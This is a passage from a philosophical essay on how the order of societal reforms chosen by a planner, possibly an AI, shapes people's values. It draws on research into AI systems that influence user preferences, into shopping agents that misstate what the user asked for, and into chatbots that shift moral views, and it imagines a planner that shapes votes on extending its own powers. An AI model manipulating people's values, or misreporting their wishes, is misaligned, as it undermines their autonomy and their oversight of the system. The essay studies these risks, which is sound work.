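The simulation by Carroll and colleagues gives a small piece of evidence that serving current wants isn't neutral. The recommender in the first row of their table was designed only to satisfy users at each moment, without planning ahead. It still moved users' preferences in the same direction as the recommender that maximised long-run engagement, though less far. The researchers built the simulated users to adapt to what they expected to see, so we can't infer much about real people from the size of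 the shift.

The planner also has to find out what people are asking for. If it sends out a questionnaire, the first change listed may gain support because of its position. Ho and Imai found that ballot order had the largest effects where voters had little other information, and most people know little about a reform they haven't lived with. The planner could easily fix this by rotating the list, as California does on its ballots.

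A subtler problem arises when an AI system interprets the request. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested AI agents that shop on a user's behalf. The researchers asked for a laptop that was light and had a long battery life, gave the two wishes equal weight, and varied only which came first in the sentence. Of the laptops it had inspected, the agent bought the one that was best on the first-mentioned wish in 45 of 50 runs with one wording and 41 of 50 with the other. The agents said in their explanations that the user wanted to prioritise that wish, although the user had expressed no priority. If the public asked such a system for "an income and companions", it might provide the income first because it was mentioned first.

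This ordering is neutral in the planner's aim, provided the planner reports the requests honestly. Its neutrality in treatment is more doubtful. Every vote counts equally, but the larger group can have its change first, and that change may then lead more people to join one side or the other.

### An order chosen by a planner that ignores values

Engineers could build a planner that gains nothing from changing what people want, instead of leaving the choice to the public. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) worked out how to do this for systems that learn to maximise a score. The easiest way for such a system to raise its score may be to change people. A recommender, for example, may get more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable.

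"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs might qualify. The paper's method removes the system's incentive to affect those beliefs, so designers don't have to specify which beliefs are desirable. They draw a diagram of what causes what and cut the arrows from the system's actions to the delicate part. They then score each action as though the delicate part had developed as it would under some default.

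They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The altered agent is scored as if the person were still on the path whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path.

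Suppose a planner is scored on how highly people rate the new programmes after ten years. An ordinary planner might pick whichever order makes people easiest to please. The altered planner would score both orders as if people still gave family a weight of 0.5, so it would have no reason to prefer an order because it changed that weight. This is neutrality in aim. A politician can only give assurances of it, but engineers can build it into a planner and test for it.

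But the effects it ignores still occur. If putting companions first is cheaper, the planner will put them first, and people's values will change just as they would under a planner who wanted the change. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method, and one of their experiments shows it. They simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, and had users become more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Yet preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommender chose at random, and faster when it was accurate, because an accurate recommender keeps showing users the same topics.

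Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to be bad. They consider stability hard to prove, but suggest that political preferences might have it because they already withstand pressure from many directions. That seems reasonable for one recommender system among many influences, but less so for national reforms that last decades, given how much communism changed East Germans' views of the state. Stability also concerns harm rather than neutrality, so a set of reforms could be stable, with no bad side effects, and still leave people with different values under each order.

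Ignored effects also may not cancel out over a long programme. Farquhar and colleagues mention a recommender for which the content a given user finds most interesting would also radicalise them. By recommending the most interesting content, the system reliably radicalises users without ever aiming to. A planner that schedules reforms by readiness could have a similar tilt. If commercial products are usually ready before public services and mostly favour individual choice, then changes that favour individual choice will repeatedly come first.

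The ice-cream agent won't push anyone into the river, but it takes the short path if someone falls in by accident. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what we want, since a system should respond to the world as it is. A planner that worked this way would also respond to accidental changes in values. If an early reform happened to loosen family ties, the planner would design later reforms for people with loose ties, and so build on a shift that nobody had chosen.

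The method also brings back the problem of baselines, because someone has to choose the default that determines the score. Designers can freeze values at their starting point, project a trend, or simulate how values would develop under a policy they trust. Farquhar and colleagues consider the last option the most principled. But a government with such a good simulator could presumably also predict how its chosen order will change people's values. If Ivanković and Moles are right about reliable prediction, that government is responsible for the change even though its planner ignores it.

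Both 2022 papers tested their methods only on simulated users or toy problems. Later work offers less hope of a complete solution. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight objectives and finds drawbacks in all of them.

### All the changes at once

A planner could try to avoid the problem by introducing the income and the companions on the same day. People would then have no years between the two changes in which to make lasting decisions, and neither group would have to wait for the other. In the example with unequal pulls, if each change acts on the starting value of 0.5, the income adds 0.2 and the companions subtract 0.1, so people end at 0.60, between the results of the two orders.

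Since 0.60 differs from both 0.56 and 0.64, doing everything at once is a third ordering with its own effect on values. Living through both changes together may also be a different experience from living through them one after the other. People who get free evenings and companions in the same month might spend the evenings with the companions before they rediscover their relatives, or might be so busy with their relatives that they leave the companions unused.

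Launching the changes on the same date would not make them take effect together either. Companion software could reach most homes within months, while the income could not start until its payments office was ready in three years, so companions would come first in practice. To make both take effect together, the planner would have to hold the companions back for three years, and people who want them would reasonably say that it had put them in a queue. With five changes, the planner would have to delay everything until the slowest was ready. Even then, some changes would alter habits within a year, while others would affect only children, whose values nobody would see for twenty years.

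Voting can block two changes that each have majority support if the planner presents them as one package. Suppose that, of 100 voters, 40 want only the income, 35 want only companions and 25 want both. The income has 65 supporters and companions have 60, so either would pass alone. But if everyone who wants just one change dislikes the other enough to vote against the package, it fails by 75 to 25. Separate votes on the same day would avoid this.

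The speed of a change can also influence values separately from its content, as the job losses in East Germany after reunification may have done. Planners can also use speed to serve an aim, as the "big bang" reformers of the 1990s did, so a planner that prefers simultaneous change may still favor certain values for people to end up with.

This approach works best for a few changes that take effect at similar speeds and don't depend on each other. Two amendments to the tax code might qualify, but an income funded by a tax on companions would not, because the companions have to be introduced first.

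### Different orders in different places

A country could address the problem with drawing lots by varying the order from place to place, as California does on its ballots. It could introduce the income first in half its towns and companions first in the other half. In the example, values across the country would then average 0.60, without every citizen having to live through the same history. Anyone who disliked how their town was changing could move to one using the other order.

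The American philosopher Robert Nozick defended a more ambitious version in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He doubted that any single kind of community could be best for everyone, and proposed a "framework for utopia" in which people can start communities on any principles they like, join those that will have them and leave when they choose. The state protects the framework and favours none of the communities within it. If the same approach were applied to the ordering of societal changes, each community would choose its own order instead of following one planner's.

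Of the six orderings, this one seems fairest to adults. By Patten's standard of fair opportunity, someone who can choose between two towns is better off than someone who lost a national vote or a coin toss. Rotation doesn't offer that kind of choice, since a California voter can't ask for a ballot with the names in a different order.

However, freedom to move is less useful to people who give family a lot of weight than to people who give it little. People who give family a lot of weight are, almost by definition, the ones who turn down a job elsewhere to stay near their parents. If their town puts companions first, they have to choose between staying near their family and living among people who share their values.

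Unequal movement then changes the towns. Suppose that after ten years, the income has raised the average weight on family to 0.7 in one town of 1,000 people, and companions have lowered it to 0.4 in another town of the same size. If 200 people with typical values for the companions town then leave it to work in the income town, and nobody moves the other way, the income town's average falls to 0.65 and the companions town's stays at 0.4. The income town now puts less weight on family because the other town's residents move more readily.

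If the 200 go in the opposite direction, the problem is different. A way of life in which three generations share a house needs enough young people to look after the old. If a fifth of a town's residents leave, most of them in their twenties, those who stay may no longer be able to live as they wish, even though nobody's values have changed. A community that draws members from another can make the other's way of life unworkable without intending to. A rule against leaving would prevent this, but it would remove the freedom that made the arrangement attractive.

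Children are the hardest case. A girl born in the companions town grows up under an order of changes she didn't choose. At eighteen she gains the right to leave, but by then ten or more years with companions have helped form the values she uses to decide whether to go. Nozick saw that children were a difficulty for his framework. He thought they should somehow learn about the alternatives, but recognised that some communities would not want them to. It would probably help if schools sent every teenager to live in the other town for a year. But a year at sixteen is short compared with a childhood, and parents who chose their town for its values may see the exchange as the state taking sides.

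The towns also have to be separate enough for their orders to differ. An income-first town can stop its shops from selling companions, but it would need to control its residents' phones to keep companion software out. Some changes, such as a new currency or a defence treaty, apply to a whole country or not at all, so the country can go through those in only one order.

### The six orderings against the four senses

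The table assumes that the order of the changes affects where values end up.

| Ordering | Neutral in aim | Neutral in effect | Neutral in treatment | Neutral against a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The course without the planner | Yes, if the planner copies it for some reason other than the values it produces | No | No, it favours whoever that course favoured | Yes, for the baseline the planner picked |
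| A random order | Yes | No | Equal chances before the draw, but not equal help after it | Only by luck |
| The order people ask for | Yes, on the planner's part | No | Equal votes, but the larger group goes first | Only if the public would have set the order anyway |
| A planner that ignores values | Yes | No | Not reliably, since cost and readiness may favour one side | No, though it may need a baseline to score its plans |
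| All at once | Depends on why the planner wants speed | No | Closer than most, if the changes take effect equally fast | Only if they would have arrived together anyway |
| Different orders in different places | Yes, if the towns choose or draw lots | No, though differences between towns may average out | Closest for adults who can move, but not for children | No |

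## Judging an ordering by the approval of the people it changes

If every available order affects what people come to value, a planner could judge an order by whether those people approve of it. We might excuse a planner who introduced the guaranteed income before artificial companions if people were later glad of that order. But people can answer differently before, during and after the changes, so somebody has to decide which answer counts.

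Thaler and Sunstein proposed that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, interprets this as meaning that people would be glad, after the nudge, that somebody nudged them, if they had all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to think and no biases. They must be glad of the nudge itself, and being glad of their choice isn't enough, because some people would rather make their own mistakes. The planner only has to work out what they would say, without actually asking them.

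### When people would be content either way

*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) sorts nudges into three kinds. In the easiest kind, people already know what they want and the nudge helps them get it. Sunstein gives the example of Luke, who has heart disease, sometimes forgets his pills, and is glad of his doctor's text messages. He compares such nudges to a GPS device, which may find a better route than the driver would but leaves the destination to the driver. The second kind helps people who struggle with self-control. In Sunstein's example, Ted wishes he had never started smoking, and he quits after the government puts graphic pictures on cigarette packets. Luke and Ted would both approve of the nudge beforehand as well as afterwards.

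The hard cases are nudges that create or change the preferences people use to judge them. For example, Mary is enrolled by default in a Bronze health plan, which is cheap but covers less, and she doesn't want to switch. If the default had been a Gold plan, which costs more and covers more, she wouldn't have wanted to switch from that either. Sunstein accepts that a planner can't use the test to decide which default to choose for Mary. The test still rules out any default that she would dislike afterwards. To choose among the rest, he suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves.

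Large reforms are likely to produce cases like Mary's. In the earlier voting example, people accepted whichever reform came first and then rejected the second, so each public would probably prefer its own society. Looking at what informed people choose wouldn't help much, because nobody has lived through both orders.

Sunstein was replying to the economist Robert Sugden, who had criticised the test in 2016. Sugden agreed that it works for people like Ted, but he doubted that many people would admit to a self-control problem. He thought that in other cases the test relies on "latent" preferences hidden beneath people's biases, which he doubted much as Hausman doubted "purified" ones. He also said that a cafeteria display can sway even people who make no errors, and concluded that nudging people towards healthy lives is plainly paternalistic.

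Sunstein answered the doubt about self-control with an online survey of about 200 people, in which 70 per cent agreed that they had some issue of self-control and 22 per cent disagreed. The question began with the statement that many people believe they have such an issue, which may have made it easier to agree. He also accepted the charge of paternalism, since he and Thaler had meant the test to limit paternalists rather than to show that they weren't paternalists. His example of someone without biases is Gretchen, who enjoyed high-calorie lunches until her employer rearranged the cafeteria, and now enjoys salad. If she had disliked the salad, the nudge would have failed the test.

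This is a reasonable defence of the test as a minimum requirement. But Sunstein himself is uneasy when planners pass the test by changing people's preferences, and he recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero comes to love Big Brother. This problem hardly matters for everyday nudges, because cases like Luke's are common enough among them, but it may matter most of the time for reforms that shape people for decades.

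### Life-changing choices

Transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, can change what a person cares about. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that the test gives no unique answer for choices about such experiences, because people might be happy with whatever they chose. They think that considering people's welfare might settle these cases, but they acknowledge serious questions about whether the goods involved can be compared.

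The planner could settle some choices between orders by comparing welfare. If putting the income first added five years to people's lives and changed little else, the planner would have a good reason to do it. But suppose one order leads to closer families and the other to more freedom to move away. The planner would then have to weigh closeness against freedom, and the two publics would disagree about how to do that. Asking each public how satisfied it is with life doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the planner would again be relying on the judgment of people the order had changed.

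A sequence can also transform people without any single step doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* gives the example of love. Smiling at an acquaintance doesn't transform anyone, nor does the first coffee or dinner, but decades later the relationship may have changed a person's whole approach to life. A planner who took special care only with life-changing reforms could therefore change people just as much through a series of small ones.

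### Asking before as well as after

Pettigrew's Happy Parent case shows a problem with counting only the later verdict. Someone prefers to remain child-free but knows that adopting a child would probably reverse that preference. The government nudges them into adopting, they love the child, and they are glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test, even though the government pushed them towards something they didn't want and relied on the adoption to make them want it.

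In another case, adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, Deborah plans to have a baby but has a virus that will be gone in three months. Because of the virus, a child conceived now would have an extremely high chance of an aggressive cancer at around age forty. If she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she wouldn't exchange them for the different child she would have had by waiting. She would then be glad she hadn't waited, but that is a bad reason to conceive now.

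One remedy is to require approval both before and after the change. This handles both cases, since neither the reluctant parent nor Deborah would approve beforehand. Pettigrew rejects this version too, because of a case he calls Unhappy Parent. Someone values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If they have a child, they will value everything less, rating life as a parent at 12 and life without children at 8. They would approve of a nudge towards parenthood both beforehand (128 against 120) and afterwards (12 against 8). Yet it seems better for them to stay child-free, with slight regret and a life they value at 120, than to become a parent and value their life at 12.

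Similarly, a society's public might vote eagerly for companions, become listless once it had them, and still find the thought of giving them up worse, so the planner would have the public's approval throughout.

Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a collection of selves at different times, with the present self choosing for all of them. The person values a possible life by taking a weighted average of the values that each self in that life would give it. A nudge is legitimate if these averages favour it both before and after the nudge.

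Suppose the present self has three quarters of the weight and the future self has one quarter. In Unhappy Parent, parenthood scores (¾ × 128) + (¼ × 12), or 99. Staying child-free scores 120, because the person's values don't change in that life. The nudge therefore fails, as Pettigrew thinks it should. In Happy Parent, the person now values being child-free at 12 and being a parent at 8, but would value being a parent at 128 after adopting. Parenthood scores (¾ × 8) + (¼ × 128), or 38, against 12 for staying child-free. Pettigrew concludes that the government may nudge this person into adopting.

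That conclusion is harder to accept. With these numbers, parenthood scores higher when judged beforehand if the future self gets more than a thirtieth of the weight. People who didn't want the government to steer them into parenthood would have to ignore their future selves almost completely. This result depends mostly on the large figure of 128, which belongs to a self that the nudge would bring into existence.

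### Who sets the weights?

Pettigrew thinks people should normally give every self some weight, unless they find its values morally abhorrent. They may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for them, or to a future self who will bear most of the consequences, and they may give less to a future self in whom they hardly recognise themselves. He offers no formula for the weights, which leaves a wide permissible range, and different weights within it can reverse the result.

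A government would also have to find out what weights people use. Pettigrew suggests it could study what they say and how they have chosen in the past, but he admits that people talk less about such weights than about their goals. Many people have never set any weights, and for them he would allow a nudge only if the government had strong evidence of how they would set them.

If there is no fact about how someone would set the weights, Pettigrew thinks the government shouldn't nudge them. He argues that a government that shapes its citizens' ends abuses its power, much as it would by requiring party-political propaganda in schools. His objection isn't that nudging violates autonomy. On one common view, people are autonomous if they endorse their ends after reflecting on them and on how they came to have them, and the nudged parent does endorse theirs. The objection about abuse of power is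 good, but it concerns who does the influencing, so the approval of the people influenced doesn't answer it.

The weights can also change over time. Before adopting, someone may give most weight to their child-free self, and afterwards to the parent they have become. Pettigrew replies that a person choosing for a group doesn't have to use the weights that other members would use in their place. This reply may be right for an individual, whose present self has to make the choice. It is less reassuring when a planner chooses for a society, because the planner could use the weights from whichever time favoured its plan.

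### A model in which preferences can change

Micah Carroll and four colleagues studied a similar problem for AI assistants in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They start from a standard model in which a system repeatedly observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a score. Normally, a fixed "reward function" determines the scores. In their version, the reward function represents how a person would rate each action given their current "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change that state as well as the outside world.

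Carroll and his colleagues define influence by comparison with inaction. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, influences someone's reward function if it changes the probabilities of the ways that function might develop, compared with a policy of doing nothing. On this definition, a system can influence people by preventing a change that would otherwise have happened. They admit that it can be hard to say what doing nothing means in practice. For a planner, it would presumably mean letting events take the course they would have taken anyway, which raises the problems with baselines already described.

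The paper's main example is Bob, to whom an AI system can show conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later exposure at +100. Three exposures therefore score 100 by the preferences he has at each moment, though they would score −300 by his original preferences. If he originally rates each step of being left alone at 10, the figure in another of the paper's examples with the same mathematical structure, then leaving him alone for three steps scores only 30. A system that maximises his total satisfaction, as he rates it at each moment, will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it has more than two steps.

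A critic might say that if the original Bob objects so strongly, he should rate the first exposure low enough to prevent this. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* replies that the later Bob could then raise his own ratings, and each could keep making his ratings more extreme to outweigh the other's, without end. Pettigrew's averages have the same problem, and they also assume that ratings from different selves share a scale.

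Diana's example has the same structure as Bob's. She is tired and scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it does so anyway, she exercises, feels energised, and wants it to nudge her in future. Many people would protect Bob but let the trainer nudge Diana, although others would say that the trainer should respect her wishes too. Bob's and Diana's ratings are the same, so a rule based only on ratings can't treat the two cases differently. If the cases do call for different treatment, the reason must be something other than the ratings, such as whether the influence misled them.

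Carroll and his colleagues compare eight objectives that designers could give a system when people's preferences can change. Most of these objectives differ in whose verdict counts. The table shows how each would affect Bob, who starts out disliking conspiracy theories.

| Objective | Preferences used to judge each step | Result for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Becomes a conspiracy theorist | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
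| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Becomes a conspiracy theorist | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Left alone | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had under inaction | Left alone | Gives up on improving preferences beyond their natural course, and can still allow unwanted influence |
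| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at that step, but the system must leave their natural development unchanged | Left alone | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those the person has at that step, with no regard for later steps | Left alone | Can reward short-term tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose the set |
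| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have, all of which must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Left alone | Often permits only inaction |

Another example shows how judging by people's starting preferences can go wrong. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate being a poet. A system that maximised his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he was constantly unhappy. Similarly, a planner who honoured only the public's present values could give people the society they had asked for and keep them in it after they could no longer stand it.

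Carroll and his colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical, and that in many settings the cautious objectives allow only inaction. Their examples are simple and invented, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a complete theory of changing preferences.

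They suggest that the model could easily represent a society by replacing one person's preferences with the society's combined preferences. The cautious objectives would be less useful there, because a society's changes happen in some order even if nobody plans them.

### Proposals since 2024

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, respond to the 2024 results. They object that ParetoUD makes the problem trivial, since inaction always passes. They would instead have a system improve people's estimated well-being within limits on how it may change people. One limit concerns conflict between layers of preference, which range from passing wants to lasting values. For example, someone might take on more work to support their family and then have no time for them. Another limit, "reflective endorsement", requires that people be reasonably satisfied with the whole history when they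 judge it by their final preferences.

Kanwal and Tran present this as a sketch and say they are not trying to guarantee neutrality. Aiming to limit influence rather than eliminate it seems sensible for large reforms. But reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final-reward objective, because Bob, the conspiracy theorist, would endorse what happened to him. Kanwal and Tran also want people's values to stay grounded in evidence and protected against manipulation, and Bob's protection would have to come from those limits.

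Other recent work distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable change partly by how the change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines which moment's moral preferences an AI system should follow when people's answers vary over time, and favours later answers only when they reflect well-formed preferences. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, includes rules for deciding whether an AI system has distorted a user's values. A changed view counts as genuine moral learning if the user has reflected on the system's perspective, integrated it thoughtfully, and feels that the new view authentically represents their values. The first two conditions concern the process, but the feeling of authenticity is another form of later approval, which skilful influence could produce.

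*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites Pettigrew's weighted averages in its argument against freezing people's preferences at one moment.

### How much later approval can prove

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which short conversations with chatbots shifted participants' moral judgements in a chosen direction, and the shifts persisted for 14 days. By then the judgements were the participants' own, so they would presumably have defended them if asked.

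People's approval of an order that has influenced them, even if sincere, is weak evidence that the planner did well, because they might have approved whatever the planner did. Suppose people approve of an order afterwards with 95 per cent probability if it was good for them and 90 per cent if it was bad. Their approval then multiplies the odds that it was good by only 95/90, or about 1.06, whereas their disapproval would halve those odds (5/10). This supports Sunstein's use of the test to rule out arrangements that people dislike. If people regret an order even after years of its influence, the planner has probably made a mistake.

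*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes a related point about markets. If an AI system can alter what people want, their buying something doesn't independently show that it is good for them. The more the system influences their preferences, the more we need other evidence, including independent measures of well-being.

### Two publics, each glad of its own history

We can apply these tests to the example with votes. One order leads to a society with the income but no companions, and the other leads to a society with companions but no income. Suppose people begin with a slight preference for the income society. The figures are invented.

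| Society | Value to people at the start | Value to the people it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Income, no companions | 55 | 80 |
| Companions, no income | 50 | 90 |

Suppose also that each public would value the other's society at only 30. If only later approval matters, both orders pass easily. If people must prefer an order both before and after the changes, only the income-first order passes. But it passes because people who haven't lived with either change prefer it by 5 points.

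Weighted averages can favour either order, depending on the weights. With three quarters of the weight on people's present values, the income society scores 61.25 and the companion society scores 60. With equal weights, the scores are 67.5 and 70, so companions should come first. They come first whenever later values get more than a third of the weight.

Now suppose people always give three quarters of the weight to the period they are in when they judge. Before the reforms, putting the income first has the higher average. Afterwards, putting companions first has the higher average, by 80 to 73.75, so neither order passes Pettigrew's test both before and after. A government can usually drop a nudge that fails the test, but this planner still has to pick an order.

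The later result is also strange in itself. The public in the income society prefers its own society by 80 to 30. Yet the averages imply that a different history would have served it better, because that history would have produced people even more enthusiastic about their own society. Companion software designed to keep its users content might have produced some of that enthusiasm.

### People who have no earlier verdict

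A girl born after both reforms has no earlier values for the planner to consult, so for her, requiring approval before and after the reforms amounts to requiring only approval after. The planner could ask her parents before the reforms begin, but they would answer according to their own values.

Such people eventually make up the whole population. Suppose a planner counts ten generations equally, and the nine later ones all value their society as highly as the first people it produced did. The present generation then has a tenth of the weight, and the companion society wins 86 to 77.5. Nearly all of that score comes from people who don't exist yet and whose values the order will help to form. But leaving them out would be hard to defend, since they will live with the result for longer than anyone who voted on it.

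The order could also affect how many people are born. Couples with free evenings might have more children than people who live with companions. Pettigrew assumes in his calculations that the weights add up to 1 in every possible life. He notes that this is harmless when each life contains the same number of selves, but possibly implausible when the numbers differ. Average approval could favour a small, delighted population over a much larger, slightly less delighted one, while total approval could favour the larger one. The planner could not choose between the average and the total by checking whether each population approved of its own society.

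The order would also affect which people are born. Adults who spent their evenings differently would meet different partners or have children at different times, and within a few generations the two orders might lead to almost entirely different populations. A woman born under one order could then hardly wish, for her own sake, that the planner had chosen the other, under which she would never have existed. Deborah's child could likewise be glad to be alive, even though Deborah should have waited. If an order serves later generations badly, the case against it may have to rest on something other than their disapproval.

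## Judging an ordering by how it was chosen and what it leaves open

People can have a complaint against an ordering even if everyone it influenced is happy with the result. They might object that the planner hid its reasons, or that their children cannot reverse the changes. Here, a planner's influence on values is legitimate if the people affected have no justified complaint against it, even though it was not neutral. Several standards are meant to identify legitimate influence without relying on people's approval.

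### Reasons the planner can state in public

Thaler and Sunstein borrow a publicity rule from Rawls, under which a government should not adopt a policy it could not or would not defend openly to its citizens. A planner who follows this rule must say why it put the income first, so that people can argue with the reason or vote against it. The rule forbids putting the income first to turn people against companions while telling them it came first because the payments office happened to be ready.

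The evidence on nudges gives little support to a planner who claims that an ordering works only if people don't know its purpose. Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, cite an experiment in which fuller disclosure could make people more likely to go along with a nudge. Sunstein writes in *The Ethics of Nudging* (Verfassungsblog, 2015) that a convincing ethical objection to a nudge is highly unlikely if the nudge has legitimate ends, is fully transparent and faces public scrutiny, though he makes an exception for manipulation.

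The exception matters because a planner can manipulate people without impairing their judgement. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) points out that people often decide by simple rules, such as taking the first option that is good enough, and that this can be sensible. He sets three conditions for a responsible nudge. The nudge should prompt people to use a rule that suits the situation, they should apply the rule by drawing on what they count as reasons, and they should be able to drop the rule when they see reason to.

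Parmer then describes a grocer who meets these conditions. The grocer puts high-profit snacks by the entrance and better snacks, at about the same price, by the tills. Customers take the first snack that satisfies them. They have reasoned well, yet they leave with the worse snack because the grocer counted on them to reason that way. The planner described earlier, which puts the income first and waits ten years before a vote on companions, does much the same. It relies on voters to reason well from values they hold because of its schedule.

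Publicity gives people some protection. If a sign over the display explained that these snacks come first because they earn the most, many customers would keep walking. Voters can't skip ten years of their lives, but they could demand an earlier vote if the planner announced its purpose at the start. Publicity doesn't help against a planner that openly picks the order to strengthen families, so people who object to that planner have to question its authority.

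If the planner is superhuman, people may also be unable to follow its reasons. Suppose it compares 120 orderings using a model with millions of variables and publishes the whole model. Few people would learn much from it. The planner could write a summary, but it would choose what to include, and if it predicts people well, it could work out which accurate summary would win the most votes.

People can still check some things without following the planner's reasoning. A patient may not understand a surgeon's biochemistry, but they can understand that an operation could leave them unable to use a hand, and they can ask a second surgeon. Citizens could likewise check whether the planner's earlier predictions came true, and whether systems built by its rivals predict the same effects from the same data. Predictions about values in twenty years can't be checked in time to help, so citizens would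 have to decide whether to trust the planner based on its shorter-term predictions.

If the planner can't explain even the main effects of an order in terms that people can weigh, publicity is a reason to choose an order whose grounds they can follow, even if the planner rates it lower. That seems worthwhile when the difference between the two is small. But if choosing the lower-rated order could mean losing many more lives, people might reasonably decide to trust a planner they can't check, though they should make that decision openly.

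### Who has the right to choose

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) distinguishes whether an AI system pursues the right objectives safely from what right it has to govern, two questions that people often merge. Good performance doesn't answer the second question. A planner could choose the order of societal changes that was best for everyone and still have had no right to choose it.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, in which a system lacks legitimacy if the people it rules don't regard its rule as rightful. Using this sense is risky for a planner that affects values, because after twenty years the planner may have influenced people's opinion of whether it should be in charge. For the public to have authority, people must do more than accept the planner. They must actually choose the order of changes and be able to stop or rearrange it.

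Kniess defends this requirement by arguing that public deliberation treats people as equals who owe one another reasons. He contrasts it with what the philosopher Bernard Williams called "government house utilitarianism", in which an enlightened elite writes simple rules for everyone else because it thinks the full reasoning would be too much for them. Following Schmidt, he adds that a policy can be transparent without being democratically legitimate.

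In his Verfassungsblog post, Sunstein also says that people who value self-government will favour nudges with democratic origins. A society might, for example, nudge its citizens to vote or commit itself in advance to a plan. He objects to a default rule that counts voters as supporters of the incumbent leader, even if they can opt out.

An ordering could have a similar effect. Suppose the planner's list includes a free AI adviser for every home, run by the planner, and a referendum on extending the planner's powers. If the advisers come first, people will vote after years of conversation with them. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports that even short conversations shifted people's moral judgements. Public authority rules out putting the advisers first, however useful they are.

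Letting people choose is problematic because earlier changes influence the voters who decide on later ones. In the earlier voting example, whichever reform came first blocked the other. A binding vote on both at the start would prevent that, but people would then have to accept companions they now found distasteful once the weight they placed on family had risen to 0.7. Earlier governments would also have influenced the first voters by building their schools and licensing their television.

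Kniess admits that his proposal looks somewhat circular. Public deliberation is supposed to guide the government's influence on preferences, but that influence partly shapes the preferences people bring to the deliberation. He replies that deliberation legitimizes the government's power, and that free and reasoned discussion can also change the preferences people already have. The second point is true, but it doesn't remove the circularity, because people who have lived with companions for ten years will bring that experience to the discussion.

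The circle is less damaging than it looks, as the drawing of electoral districts suggests. In many American states, legislators draw the districts they will run in. Somebody always has to draw the boundaries, so reformers try to give the job to people who won't gain from the result, as California has done with an independent commission, rather than give up on elections. Similarly, whoever proposes an order of reforms should not stand to gain power or money from the values it produces, and opponents of each reform should keep a platform while they are losing.

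Even with these safeguards, something will have shaped voters' values, as is true of every voter who ever lived. A voter has a much more serious complaint if a planner gave them certain values to win their vote, and a planner can avoid doing that.

Requiring more than a simple majority would only partly help. Fabian and Dold think a simple majority is too low a bar for nudging a population, though they don't propose a figure. A two-thirds rule would make it harder for a planner to push through a reform after moving a few voters. But once companions were on sale, the same rule would keep them on sale even if 60 per cent of people wanted them gone.

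### Goods that are useful whatever people value

Voters can choose an order of changes that harms them and later come to accept the harm. Kniess imagines a country where most people prefer an unhealthy diet, but a few of them sometimes eat well despite that preference. A government that nudged those few back to their usual food would respect their preferences and also help pass them on.

Kniess looks for a firmer basis than existing preferences in Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing what they will value. People in that position would want some protection against their own bad judgement, as Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. Since they don't know their own goals, they can ask only for things that help with almost any goal, which Rawls called primary goods. Kniess's list includes health and wealth but not a religious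 education, which is useful only for some plans of life.

Kniess thinks a government's use of the list should depend on how firmly people hold their preferences. If the preferences are malleable, the government should improve people's share of primary goods. If they are robust, it should follow them, provided that they are fair to others and that satisfying them won't shape later preferences in ways that reduce people's primary goods. In the example, the government would respect what people already think about their families but judge companions mainly by their effects on things like health and savings. If putting companions first led people to go out less and die two years earlier, that would count heavily against this order, even if everyone ended up content with it.

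Rawls's list of primary goods may not be neutral. Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that these goods are less useful for ways of life that depend on a particular kind of society. Suppose everyone gets a hundred dollars a week. The money directly helps someone who wants to live alone. But someone who wants three generations under one roof needs the cooperation of relatives, who can now afford to move out.

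The list can also depend on the order. Few people in 1990 would have said that everyone needs a mobile phone, but in many places it is now hard to deal with a bank without one. If companions come first, employers and clinics might start to communicate through them, and a companion could then look like something any rational person would want. A planner that consulted the list only after the first reform would be using a list that the reform had already influenced.

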